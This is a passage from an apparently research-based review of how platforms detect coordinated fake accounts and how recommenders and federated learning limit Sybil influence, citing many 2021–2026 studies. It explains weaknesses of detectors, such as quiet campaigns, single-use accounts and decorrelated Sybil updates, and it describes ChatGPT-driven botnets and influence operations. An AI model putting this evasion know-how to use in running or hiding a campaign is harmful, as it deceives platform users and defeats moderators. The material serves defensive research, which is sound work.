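The last detector gives each post an embedding, as recommenders do for videos, and compares the embeddings. It recognised the same message in different words, and even across Russian and English. It had trouble only with quiet campaigns, in which each channel posted one vaguely worded campaign message a day among its ordinary posts. Its AUC for these was still 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten channels it rated most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The others were real channels that closely resembled each other.

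Many real networks are much less careful. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) describes 734,173 coordinated, mostly commercial Chinese-language accounts in the Japanese-language part of X. X had suspended nearly all of them. The suspended accounts had kept to more rigid schedules than the others, which is consistent with regular timing making accounts easier to detect, but they were also newer.

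### Changes in an account's own behaviour

Investigators can also find evidence in an account's own history, without comparing its posts with those of other accounts. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, turned each account's activity into a string of symbols. For example, a reply, a long pause, a new post, another pause and a repost become "p.T.r". They cut the string into segments, for example at every pause of more than an hour, and measured how much each segment differed from the one before. They did the same for the type of content, such as links, hashtags and images. A program then compared the resulting profile of 20 numbers with the profiles of known accounts.

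Real people's habits changed moderately. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, possibly because an operator had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways.

Across 32 campaigns on Twitter, the method based on behaviour change had a mean F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a method based on shared timing, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.53 for shared retweets. But the timing and retweet methods did better on a botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write its posts, where both scored 0.99 and behaviour change scored 0.94. The accounts still retweeted the same things at similar times.

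The average of 0.88 probably overstates how well the method would work on a live platform. Each test included equal numbers of campaign accounts and ordinary accounts. The program also classified each account by comparing it with all the others in the test, including those from the same campaign. A platform looking for a new campaign has no examples from that campaign, and Vargas and colleagues found that their classifier did much worse without them.

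### Distorted totals

Instead of starting with suspicious accounts, a platform can start with suspicious results. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first compare a batch of ratings with the item's usual mix, without looking at who gave them:

evidence = distance from the usual mix − distance expected by chance

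The distance is how many stars the ratings would have to move, on average, to match the usual mix. Suppose a kettle's ratings are normally half 4s and half 5s, but the latest batch of 30 has six 4s and twenty-four 5s. Nine ratings would have to move by one star, so the distance is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3. A random batch of 30 would differ by about 0.07 on average, so the evidence is 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.23.

The method then scores each account by adding up the evidence from the batches to which it contributed. An account that appeared in eight batches like the kettle's would score about 1.8. An equally active account in ordinary batches would score near zero, because the positive and negative amounts cancel out.

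Guo and colleagues tested whether reusing accounts makes them easier to detect. In batches of 30 real Amazon reviews, they changed six ratings to five stars and assigned those ratings to invented accounts. They kept the ratings the same and varied the number of accounts. When each invented account gave one rating, the AUC was 0.500, no better than guessing. It rose to 0.626 when each gave four and 0.797 when each gave 16. An operator who saves money by reusing accounts therefore makes them easier to identify.

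A much simpler method, counting each account's ratings, did better in that comparison. Its AUC was at least 0.998 once the invented accounts had two or more ratings, presumably because few real reviewers had that many in the data. To remove this clue, Guo and colleagues matched each invented account with a twin that had the same activity in an unaltered copy of the reviews. Counting then became useless, while the distortion score had an AUC of 0.744. The distortion score therefore carries information beyond the number of ratings, although no platform has an unaltered copy of its data.

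In a more realistic search among about 1.68 million real reviewers, an investigator would have had to check 5,144 accounts on average to find half of the invented ones by distortion, compared with 907 by counting. The invented accounts all had eight ratings, which was unusual and made them easier to find by counting.

False ratings can also make a batch look more normal if the real ratings have drifted from the item's usual mix. In one test with only three altered ratings per batch, the AUC was 0.18, so the invented accounts mostly looked less suspicious than their twins. The method also can't identify accounts that an Operator uses once and abandons.

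Rating distortion can still improve detection when combined with other evidence. Guo and colleagues mixed accounts that distorted ratings with accounts that repeatedly reviewed the same products as a team. Detection based on distortion alone had an AUC of 0.624, compared with 0.750 for teamwork alone and 0.874 for both together.

### Do the items in a profile make sense together?

A fake profile in a shilling attack may contain ratings with normal-looking values for an odd collection of items. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to look for such collections. A first check, which needs little computation, picks out users who closely resemble another user or choose unusually many unpopular items. The language model then reads the titles and descriptions of everything those users chose and judges whether a real person is likely to have chosen them.

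The researchers tested this on film, news and clothing datasets, using six kinds of shilling attack and one fake user for every 100 real ones. They trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters for the task, and it did better than a general-purpose model with 70 billion. On average it caught 99.4% to 100% of the fake users, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged 0.07% to 0.51% of real users. An older method based on clusters of similar users wrongly flagged a quarter of the real users in the film data.

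Because fake accounts are rare, a small difference in the false alarm rate greatly changes the share of flagged users who are real. About one flagged user in 15 would be real at a rate of 0.07%, compared with about one in three at 0.51%, the rate for clothing.

The model was trained on examples of all six attacks, but it also caught at least 96.7% of the fakes from two other attacks that were not in its training data. The tests did not include fake shoppers with their own personalities and tastes, like those Gu and colleagues created with GPT-4o-mini. Such profiles might be harder to catch because their items are meant to make sense together.

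### Shared software

Twitter used to record which app had sent each tweet. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) used these records to study 43 influence operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. The data on the Internet Research Agency included five apps that used just 12 accounts. The accounts only retweeted, mixing posts by real news organisations with posts by fake local ones. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours, which suggests that one party controlled them all.

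Shared software can also make unrelated Operators look connected. Pote and colleagues found that a Turkish and a Russian group were clustered together only because both contained users of Hootsuite, a commercial tool for scheduling posts. Another 48 apps, all named "erased" followed by a number, appeared in operations from a dozen places, including Mexico, Iran and Serbia. The apps were probably part of a service that different Operators rented, so they may identify a supplier rather than the people behind a campaign.

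Adding app use to five other kinds of evidence raised the median AUC across 26 campaigns from 0.56 to 0.64. The improvement was consistent except for Cuba, but 0.64 is still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The detector had no labelled examples to learn from, which makes its task harder than the one Ariyarathne and colleagues set. X has since removed the app information from the data it provides, so outsiders can no longer run this check on new campaigns.

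Apps can make real users appear to be taking part in a coordinated promotion. Pote and colleagues created a test account and connected it to one of the RoundYearFun online games. Without notice, the game made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts.

### Traces at the AI provider

An AI company can find evidence of a campaign before anything appears on a social platform. In the Data Center Bandwagon case, OpenAI had the users' instructions to ChatGPT and the internal work reports they had asked it to polish. The reports described the team's plans for building believable accounts and keeping them running, which data on posting times would not have revealed as directly.

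OpenAI still needed evidence from X to find the rest of a network. It connected the accounts behind the false claims of stolen ChatGPT data to the Tech and Tariffs campaign partly because accounts from both groups had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

A provider has this evidence only if the Operator uses its AI, and no provider has any if the model runs on the Operator's own computer. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that a Russian operation OpenAI had previously exposed came back and also used other companies' tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that such activity is rarely limited to one platform. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find, and Anthropic reports that it shares intelligence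 with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

### Parliaments, activists and fans

Most of these methods detect coordination, which is not the same as deception. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) distinguishes coordination, inauthenticity and harm, any of which can occur without the others. For example, activists may coordinate openly under their own names, and a malicious person may run a single fake account without coordinating with anyone. Researchers have had good results finding coordinated groups, but only limited success telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones.

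Platforms' own rules have added to the confusion. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza et al., 2024) reviews 125 papers and the definitions that major platforms use. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018, and in 2021 it added rules against "coordinated social harm", which apply to networks of mostly authentic users. Moderators can't determine which rule applies, if any, just from a detector's finding that a group is coordinated.

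Vargas and colleagues' classifier mistook the US Congress for a disinformation campaign when members reacted to the 2019 State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency. It made the same mistake with the UK Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. On each occasion, hundreds of real politicians had a good reason to post about the same subject on the same day.

Protesters and fans also have reasons to coordinate. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes one coordinated group made up of protesting activists. Another group had the second-lowest level of coordination in the study, so earlier methods would have missed it, but its use of propaganda pointed to malicious intent. Users can also look coordinated without organising, since viral trends, memes and hashtags can synchronise people who have never been in contact,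 as Di Marco and colleagues note.

Detectors may also produce more false alarms for some political communities than for others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis adjusted their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign, then checked which real channels it flagged. It flagged about 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 27% of Iran-aligned channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. During the war between Israel and Iran, a detector based on shared words instead flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli percentages are rough because there were only eight such channels. Real channels were most at risk of being flagged when they repeated the same sources as one another, whichever side they supported.

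These were flags in experiments, and none of the studies measured how many activists or fans a platform has actually removed by mistake.

### Who decides which accounts were fake?

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which accounts were fake, and they seldom do. Most rely on lists of accounts that a platform has removed. These lists leave out every network the platform missed, so a detector can score highly by finding the kinds of accounts the platform already finds, even if it misses the same networks.

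To know exactly which accounts are fake, researchers can add fake accounts to real data, as Guo and colleagues and Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, but they have to guess how a real Operator would behave. In the Telegram study, the fake channels were only two weeks old, whereas real campaigns often use older accounts. Some of the supposedly real channels may also have been coordinated without the researchers' knowledge.

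Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of Telegram in which a language model ran every channel, so that they would know which channels were coordinated. No detector worked well in the simulation. The detector based on meaning, which had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data, had an AUC of about 0.6. The simulated channels all reacted to the news in similar ways, and by the detector's measure a typical one was about 40 times more similar to its neighbours than a typical real channel was to its own.

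In two runs of the simulation, 15 ordinary channels restated one of the campaign's stories within a day of seeing it, and the detector then flagged 11 of them as suspicious. A platform that acted on such flags would punish people for believing the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real discussion may also become more uniform as people use AI to write more of their posts, which would make campaigns harder to detect.

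## How can a learning system limit the influence of many accounts?

A learning system can limit each account's influence without knowing which accounts are fake. Limiting the combined influence of a group of accounts is much harder. It requires an assumption about how fake accounts differ from real people's accounts, and all the known methods also reduce the influence of some new or unusual users.

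### A cap on each account

The simplest cap is gradient clipping. Engineers choose a maximum amplitude, *c*, and the system shrinks any larger gradient to that size without changing its direction:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, *c* ÷ amplitude)

If the cap *c* is 1, a gradient of (30, −40), which has an amplitude of 50, becomes (0.6, −0.8). Under such a cap, Cao and Gong's fake clients would have gained nothing by multiplying their updates by a million. But the cap is hard to choose, because lowering it to restrict attackers further also shrinks the gradients of honest users, some of which are naturally very large.

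The median needs no such setting. It is the middle value when all the reports are in order, so it depends on how many reports lie on each side, not on how far away they are. In the earlier example, the reports of 1,000 honest users lie evenly between −1 and 1, about 0.002 apart, and their median is 0. If ten fake accounts each report 101, or a million, the middle moves up by five places and the median rises to 0.01. With 300 fake accounts, the middle moves up by 150 places and the median reaches 0.3.

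The table shows how far fake accounts can move three kinds of average.

| Fake accounts | Plain mean | Mean of reports limited to −1 to 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Anywhere | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 300 | Anywhere | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | Anywhere | 0.50 | Anywhere |

The median does no better here than the limited mean, because the honest reports are spread across the whole permitted range. If they all lay between −0.1 and 0.1, 300 fake accounts could move the median only to 0.03, but they would still move the limited mean to 0.23.

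There are several ways to extend the median to a model's many numbers. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compares eight rules for combining updates. One takes the median of each number separately. The trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values of each number and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Each update pulls on it with the same strength at any distance, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a more extreme update.

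Farhadkhani and colleagues built the same principle into the loss. Their systems penalise the distance between each user's personal model and the shared one, and the form of the penalty determines how hard a user can pull:

| Penalty | Pull on the shared model | Pull at a distance of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared: λ × distance² | 2λ × distance | 2,000λ |
| Plain: λ × distance | λ | λ |
| Smoothed: λ × √(1 + distance²) | λ × distance ÷ √(1 + distance²) | Just under λ |

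With the plain or smoothed penalty, every gradient that a user could honestly send lies inside a ball of radius λ, and the server can ignore any gradient outside it. The equivalence theorem also covers these penalties, so an account cannot exceed this limit by inventing data. The experiment with ten honest users used the plain penalty, which stopped the lone attacker.

Capping each account's influence at λ removes the advantage of extreme values, but an Operator can compensate by adding more accounts. A hundred accounts that push in the same direction can still have a combined influence of 100λ. The median has the same weakness, since 300 fake accounts move it 30 times as far as ten do.

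Weighting accounts by how much data they supply can undo the cap. Malkani tested this with data from hospitals that train a shared model. In a set of skin images, one of six centres held 53.4% of the training data. When the server weighted the median by the number of images, the result was always that centre's update, whatever the other five sent. When that centre attacked, the attack itself reduced accuracy by 16 to 25 percentage points under rules that depended on these weights, but by only 2 to 4 points under rules that counted every centre equally. Online accounts can inflate their weight more easily than hospitals can, because activity is easier to fabricate than patients.

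### Less weight for accounts that act alike

A few accounts can outvote honest users on a narrow subject. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different digit. They then added Sybils that labeled images of 1s as 7s. One Sybil made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. The two Sybils outnumbered the only honest client with images of 1s.

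Rules that discard outliers can make the problem worse. Fung and colleagues tested one called Multi-Krum, which removes the updates farthest from their nearest neighbours. Each honest client had different data, so the honest updates were far apart, while the Sybils' updates were close together. Multi-Krum therefore removed honest clients' updates.

Their own method, FoolsGold, treats closeness as suspicious. The server adds up each client's updates over time and compares the direction of the total with that of every other client. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In outline, the method first sets

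weight = 1 − highest similarity to any other client

If 1,000 Sybils have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, each gets a weight of only 0.01, but their total weight is still 10, as much as ten honest clients. FoolsGold therefore stretches the scale so that weights near 0 become exactly 0 and weights near 1 become 1, and adding more copies then doesn't increase their total weight. In the most extreme test, it stopped an attack by 990 Sybils against ten honest clients.

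FoolsGold can be used without knowing how many accounts are fake, but it does not guarantee a limit on the damage they can do. Its mathematical analysis covers whether training converges, while the evidence that it protects against attacks comes from experiments. The method assumes that Sybils' updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. This held in the tests even when all the honest clients had the same mix of data, because each trained on different random samples. The method did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other Sybils' updates to match, and in one such test it wrongly penalised an honest client. Sybils can also coordinate to make their updates less alike, though this may weaken their combined effect.

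FoolsGold requires the server to see each client's update, so it does not work with privacy methods that reveal only the total. The server must also compare every pair of clients, which *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies as a barrier to large systems. A million clients would require about 500 billion comparisons. New users start with no penalty, but one who joins to support the same song as thousands of other fans could look like a Sybil, as could those fans.

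### Votes that travel through trusted links

SumUp, the vote-counting system in Tran, Min and colleagues' *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009), limits a group's votes according to its trust links, such as friendships, with real users. A vote counts only if it can travel along a chain of these links to a trusted vote collector, and each link can carry a limited number of votes. Links close to the collector carry more, because many honest votes have to pass through them, but a link farther away carries just one. If an operator has persuaded real users to accept 100 links to its Sybil accounts, about 100 fake votes can get through, whether there are 200 Sybils or 200,000.

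The system starts with capacity for 100 votes near the collector and doubles it until the votes fill less than half of it. In tests on the YouTube and Flickr networks with 100 links to attackers, SumUp counted no more than about one fake vote per attacker link on average. It also counted more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted. The limit holds only with high probability, because an attacker who happens to be close to the collector can send more votes. To counter this, the collector can report bad votes, which reduces the capacity of the links that carried them and eventually removes those links. An honest user whose links also carried an attacker's votes may be unable to vote for a while.

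The method depends on trust links being hard to get. On Renren, the Sybils in the largest cluster averaged about 154 links each to real users, so a limit of one vote per link would have let them all vote. The method also excludes new users' votes until they have links.

Yu, Shi and colleagues argued in *DSybil* that even one fake vote per link is too many for a recommender. If the average user has ten links and an attacker takes over one real account in 1,000, the attacker has enough links to cast fake votes equal to 1% of the number of users. On many sites, 1% of users or fewer vote on any one item, so the fake votes could match the real ones in number.

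Replies and retweets may be better evidence of trust than friendships. In *TrueTop*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) observed that Twitter users often followed strangers but were more selective about whom they retweeted, answered or mentioned. Their method for finding influential users starts by giving credit to a few accounts. In each round, every account passes its credit to those it has interacted with, and the process stops early, before much credit can reach the Sybils. Sybils can retweet each other as often as they like, but they receive little credit unless real users respond to them. The method would probably have given a low score to the Syrian botnet, which got almost all its retweets from its own accounts, but also to a new user whom nobody had answered yet.

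### Influence that accounts have to earn

Another way to limit a group is to give new accounts almost no influence and let them earn more by being useful. In Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, the recommender records how each new rating changes its prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the item, the recommender can work out whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. Each rater's account gains credit for improvements and loses it for harm, and the algorithm, called the Influence Limiter, limits the next rating so that

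greatest possible harm = credit earned so far + *c* ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and *c* is the maximum total harm allowed. With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, a new account can add at most 0.001 to the total prediction error. An account that has reduced the error by 0.2 can later add up to 0.201. An operator can therefore use accounts to reduce the error first and increase it later, but the net harm from 1,000 accounts can never exceed 1.

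This guarantee is stronger than FoolsGold's and requires no assumption about how many raters are honest, but it does assume that users eventually rate enough items themselves to show whose ratings helped. It also counts only a rating's immediate effect on one prediction, so a rating that misleads the recommender about later items goes unpunished. Resnick and Sami considered this a serious gap because an attacker can often anticipate such effects.

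This protection also discards useful information from honest newcomers. The amount lost before an honest rater earns full influence grows with log(*n* ÷ *c*). Protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, with *c* still at 1, roughly doubles this loss. Resnick and Sami proved that no method with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of this order. At first, an expert's ratings look much like a lucky guesser's, so a system that restrains the guesser must also restrain the expert. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of Sybils, since it would have to ignore every genuine rater as well.

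DSybil also relies on earned trust, but for items that a user finds either good or bad, such as news stories. For each reader, it keeps a separate trust score for every voter, starting at zero. It recommends a story if the combined trust of the story's voters passes a threshold. If no story qualifies, it picks one at random. When the reader likes a random pick, the voters for it who had no trust share a small fixed amount, and then the trust of everyone who voted for it doubles. When the reader dislikes a recommendation, its voters lose half their trust.

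Nobody gains trust when a reader likes a story that had already passed the threshold for recommendation. This rule stops Sybils from gaining trust by voting for stories that would have been recommended anyway. It can also stop honest voters from gaining trust, but Yu and colleagues proved that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The doubling explains why huge numbers of Sybils do limited damage. The fixed amount that new voters share is half the threshold. If a thousand voters share it, a useful voter starts with 1/2,000 of the threshold and passes it after 11 doublings. If ten billion share it, the same voter needs 35. The expected number of bad recommendations is therefore at most proportional to

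*D* × log(*M*)

where *M* is the largest number of Sybils that vote for any one story. *D* is the smallest number of like-minded voters, called guides, who between them have voted for a large share of the stories that the reader would like.

In an experiment based on a year of votes from the news site Digg, each story had an average of 1,239 honest voters and up to ten billion Sybils. Only about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad. The figure was 6% for readers who had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and 4% for those who had used it for a month.

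Yu and colleagues say that DSybil can resist an unlimited number of Sybils over time, which seems to contradict Resnick and Sami's proof. But DSybil needs a limit on how many Sybils vote for one story, and its losses grow with that number. It also relies on the usual voting pattern, in which a few very active voters cover many good stories, while Resnick and Sami's proof allows for the worst case. A reader with rare tastes may have no guides. New readers get the weakest protection, and a new voter has no influence on a reader until that reader likes a random pick the voter supported.

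### A privacy guarantee that fades with numbers

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. It does this by limiting how much that person's data can change the result, so it also limits what one fake account can do. If ε is the strength of the guarantee, then for any outcome of training

probability with the account ≤ e^ε × probability without it

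Smaller values of ε give more protection. For a group of *k* accounts, the limit becomes e^(*k*ε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and a video would otherwise have a 1% chance of appearing in a stranger's list. One account can raise that chance to at most 1.1%, and ten accounts can raise it to at most 2.7%. For a hundred accounts, the factor is about 22,000, so there is no useful limit.

Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by clipping each user's contribution and adding random noise to the total. To hold 1,000 accounts to the limit that ten had in this example, ε would have to be 0.001, which requires about a hundred times as much noise with standard methods. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that large models can't avoid this trade-off. The known limits on accuracy, both for private training and for training that resists poisoning, get worse as a model gains parameters and as its users differ more.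 They also object to calling a model safe for large-scale deployment just because it meets a definition of privacy or poisoning resistance, given how widespread misinformation is.

### A defended recommender

These guarantees mostly concern simplified systems, and work on modern recommenders relies more on experiment than on proof. In *Trust-GRS* (2025), Mu, Liu and colleagues defended recommenders that learn from the network of links between users and items. They noticed that early in training, the loss fell faster for fake profiles than for real ones, perhaps because the fake profiles resembled each other and were easier to learn.

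Deleting the users with the lowest loss left some fake profiles in the data, and the recommender still suggested the promoted items. When 10% of the data was deleted, about a third of what was removed was real. The largest deletions tested reduced the quality of recommendations by as much as 41%.

Trust-GRS instead looks for items that many of those users share and estimates the probability that each item is the target of an attack. It then uses these probabilities to estimate how likely each user is to be fake, including users outside the original group, and reduces the effect of suspect users and items on the rest of the network.

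The tests covered three datasets and 12 kinds of attack, with fake profiles equal to 5% of users. Without a defence, the promoted items had hit ratios between 0.04% and 1.3% in lists of 50. With Trust-GRS, the hit ratio was zero in all 36 combinations of dataset and attack, and Mu and colleagues report that ordinary recommendations did not get worse. However, the attacks reached few people even without a defence, so Trust-GRS had only a small effect to remove.

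A hit ratio of zero also means the item reached nobody who might have wanted it. If an Operator promotes somebody else's song, a defence like this could in principle suppress the song along with the fake profiles. The defence also depends on fake profiles being easier to learn than real ones, which may not be true for every new kind of profile.

### Why disagreement weakens every robust rule

Under the limits that Farhadkhani and colleagues derived, attackers can have more influence when honest users disagree more. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that if a majority of users are honest and those honest users all send the same value, a robust rule returns exactly that value. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains that attackers can only shift the result from one honest value to another, which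 does little harm when those values are close together. In its experiments, with 30 attackers for every 100 honest participants, two robust rules broke down as the honest participants' data became more varied.

When users are divided, the median can ignore a large minority and let a modest number of fake accounts control the result. Suppose 600 honest users report −1 and 400 report 1. The median is −1, the same as it would be without the 400. If an operator adds 201 fake accounts that report 1, the median jumps to 1 and the 600 no longer affect it. The mean moves only from −0.2 to about 0.

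*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that any rule meeting a common definition of robustness must sometimes ignore a minority completely. The definition requires the result to stay close to the mean of the honest users, whichever users those are, with a permitted error proportional to their disagreement. Suppose a rule can tolerate 100 hostile accounts out of 1,000, and 900 accounts report 0 while 100 report 1. If the 100 are hostile, the 900 honest users agree perfectly, so the permitted error is zero and the rule must return 0. The reports would be identical if the 100 were honest people with a different opinion, so the rule must return 0 in that case too, although the true mean would be 0.1.

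Engineers therefore have to decide how large a minority of accounts to ignore. If they design the system to resist more fake accounts, it will also ignore larger groups of real people.

Robust rules can reduce the influence of large honest participants as well as small ones. When Malkani trained models on hospital data without any attack, most of these rules gave less influence to whichever hospital had the most unusual updates. In a heart disease study, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the data, but in two other datasets the larger institutions tended to lose influence. Ignoring real participants can also do more harm than an attack. When the largest centre in the skin-image data turned hostile, rules that counted centres equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because they no longer had its honest data, and 2.3 to 3.8 points because of what it sent.

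Sincere people disagree on questions of opinion, such as which words are abusive. Farhadkhani and colleagues use this example to argue that discarding a user's data as an outlier can amount to rejecting a minority's viewpoint, which would be unethical. A person who reports an unusual opinion can always say that it is honest, and the system has no correct answer to check it against.

Rules based on reputation can have a similar effect. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulated 100 AI agents that voted on what to include in a shared knowledge base. Votes from agents with better records had more weight, and newcomers' votes had the minimum. Under moderate pressure from unreliable agents, 82.6% of what the group accepted was correct, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. Under heavier pressure, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. But agents gained reputation partly by voting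 for the group's final decision, so an agent that was right when most others were wrong would lose influence. Keeping votes secret until everybody had voted contributed more to the improvement than reputation did.

Openly organised groups, such as fans who all add the same song to their playlists, could lose influence under the median because they are far from the majority, or under FoolsGold because they are close to each other.

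### Can a system be robust and fair?

One way to keep minority users' updates from being treated as outliers is to divide accounts into random groups, average the updates in each group and take the median of the averages. Most groups contain both majority and minority users, so their averages are closer together and the minority still contributes. But one fake account can spoil its group's average. Dividing 1,000 accounts into groups of ten gives 100 averages, and their median can withstand fewer than 50 fake accounts, compared with nearly 500 without grouping.

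*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes this loss of tolerance and the extra computation required. It also cites a method that mixes each update with its nearest neighbours, which is known to help when fewer than one in nine accounts are hostile.

A small set of trusted data can also help to distinguish unusual users from hostile ones. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied federated systems that give more weight to people whom the model serves badly. These people send large updates, and size alone cannot distinguish their updates from an attacker's, so a defence that rejects large updates can reject the people the system was meant to help.

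FUSE uses 20 trusted examples of each category to work out which directions an honest update could take. A client whose data come mostly from one category may send an unusual update, but it should still be a mixture of those directions. The server first removes implausibly large updates, then any that don't fit such a mixture. It discarded at most 9.7% of the updates from the worst-served honest clients. Against the most damaging of seven attacks, FUSE was 3.9 to 30.1 points more accurate than the best alternative, depending on the dataset. Without an attack, it was up to 2.6 points less accurate than the best alternative.

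The experiments with FUSE mostly involved tasks with a correct answer, such as recognising an object in a photograph. For a recommender, somebody would have to choose trusted examples of good taste. The Influence Limiter and DSybil partly avoid that problem because they can judge each account by its usefulness to a particular person, so a voter whom most people find useless can still be trusted for the few who share the voter's interests.

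A more direct solution is to verify identities and give each person equal weight. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that safe learning requires cryptographically signed data, which provably come from a known source. If each source were a different person, an Operator would count once, and 100 people with an unusual opinion would count 100 times, as would a fan club with 100 members. The system could then take the mean of limited reports instead of discarding outliers. In the divided population, the result would stay at −0.2, and one dishonest person could move it by only about 0.001.

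Equal weight gives an expert no more influence than a guesser, whereas the Influence Limiter lets the expert earn more over time. It also doesn't stop a firm from paying 500 real people to like a post, and Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that even authentic users have reasons to exaggerate what they want others to see. Douceur observed that one person can hold many signing keys, so equal weight protects a system only if somebody can check that each key belongs to a different person.

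## What makes fake accounts cheap, and what raises their price?

A fake account can cost less than one euro cent, mainly because platforms usually check new users by sending a code to a phone number, and phone numbers are cheap in much of the world. Stricter checks, faster removal of fake accounts and limits on each account's influence make an attack more expensive, but most of these measures also burden some honest users.

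### An attack as a budget

For an Operator with a fixed sum to spend, a rough estimate is

influence bought = accounts affordable × share that survives × influence of each

Suppose an Operator has €1,000, and each account costs €0.50, including content and upkeep. That buys 2,000 accounts. If half of them survive long enough to be useful, and each survivor puts a video into the lists of five more people, the campaign reaches 5,000 people at €0.20 each.

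If the platform doubles the cost of an account, halves the survival rate, or halves each account's influence, the campaign reaches 2,500 people. If the platform does all three, the campaign reaches only 625 people, at €1.60 each. Because the factors multiply, several modest measures can achieve as much as one drastic one.

In practice, the factors affect each other. For example, accounts that act rarely may survive longer, but each has less influence. Influence also varies far more than the other two factors. In the shilling experiments, it ranged from about one extra person for every six fake accounts to 44 extra people per account. At those rates, the same €1,000 would reach between 160 and 44,000 people.

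### The NATO StratCom experiment

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to see how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the round that ran from September to November 2025. The researchers set up 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts. They ordered engagement for them from ten commercial providers, then tracked how fast it arrived, which accounts supplied it and how much remained weeks later.

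They received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. They identified 30,011 accounts that supplied them, with an average of about three actions each. On average, 76.5% of an order arrived within 72 hours, compared with 96% in 2024.

The cost of this engagement is less clear. The report gives it as €252, but gives the same figure as the total for a separate test of advertisements. The figure probably belongs to the advertising test, whose two itemised costs, €130 and €121, add up to €251. The report also puts ten cryptocurrency payments to the providers at about $230 in total, which suggests that the engagement cost a similar amount. At €252, each action would have cost about a quarter of a cent.

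After five weeks, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024, 14% in 2022 and 20% in 2021. This is an average of seven platforms' removal rates, so the share of all 30,011 accounts removed may differ. Excluding Bluesky, which was new to the experiment in 2025, the average was 49.7%.

The table adds a rough price per surviving account, which is the market price of an account divided by the share that lasted five weeks.

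| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Price per survivor (euro cents) | Engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 | 96% | 1,788 | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7.2 | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 14.9 | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 25.8 | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14.1 | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1.0 | 84% |
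| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 | 68% or 83% |

An account on X cost less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, but X removed so many more that the price per surviving account was about the same. These figures are only a guide, because the accounts that supplied the engagement may have differed from those on general sale.

TikTok has two figures in the last column because the report gives the share of engagement that remained as 83.13% in its text and 68.13% in its table. Either would be an improvement on 99.85% in 2024, and the average for all seven platforms is 72% or 74%, depending on which is used. The report is also inconsistent about X, which removed about half of the fake accounts according to the summary and 82% according to the detailed results.

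Deleting an account does not necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half without any drop in engagement. Even when a platform removes the likes, a recommender that trains every day may already have learned from them.

The platforms did little when the researchers reported a sample of the accounts. Facebook removed the highest share, nearly a quarter, and X removed only 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake engagement from posts that the researchers reported, but not from the others. It could evidently confirm fake engagement when someone reported it, even though its routine checks had missed it.

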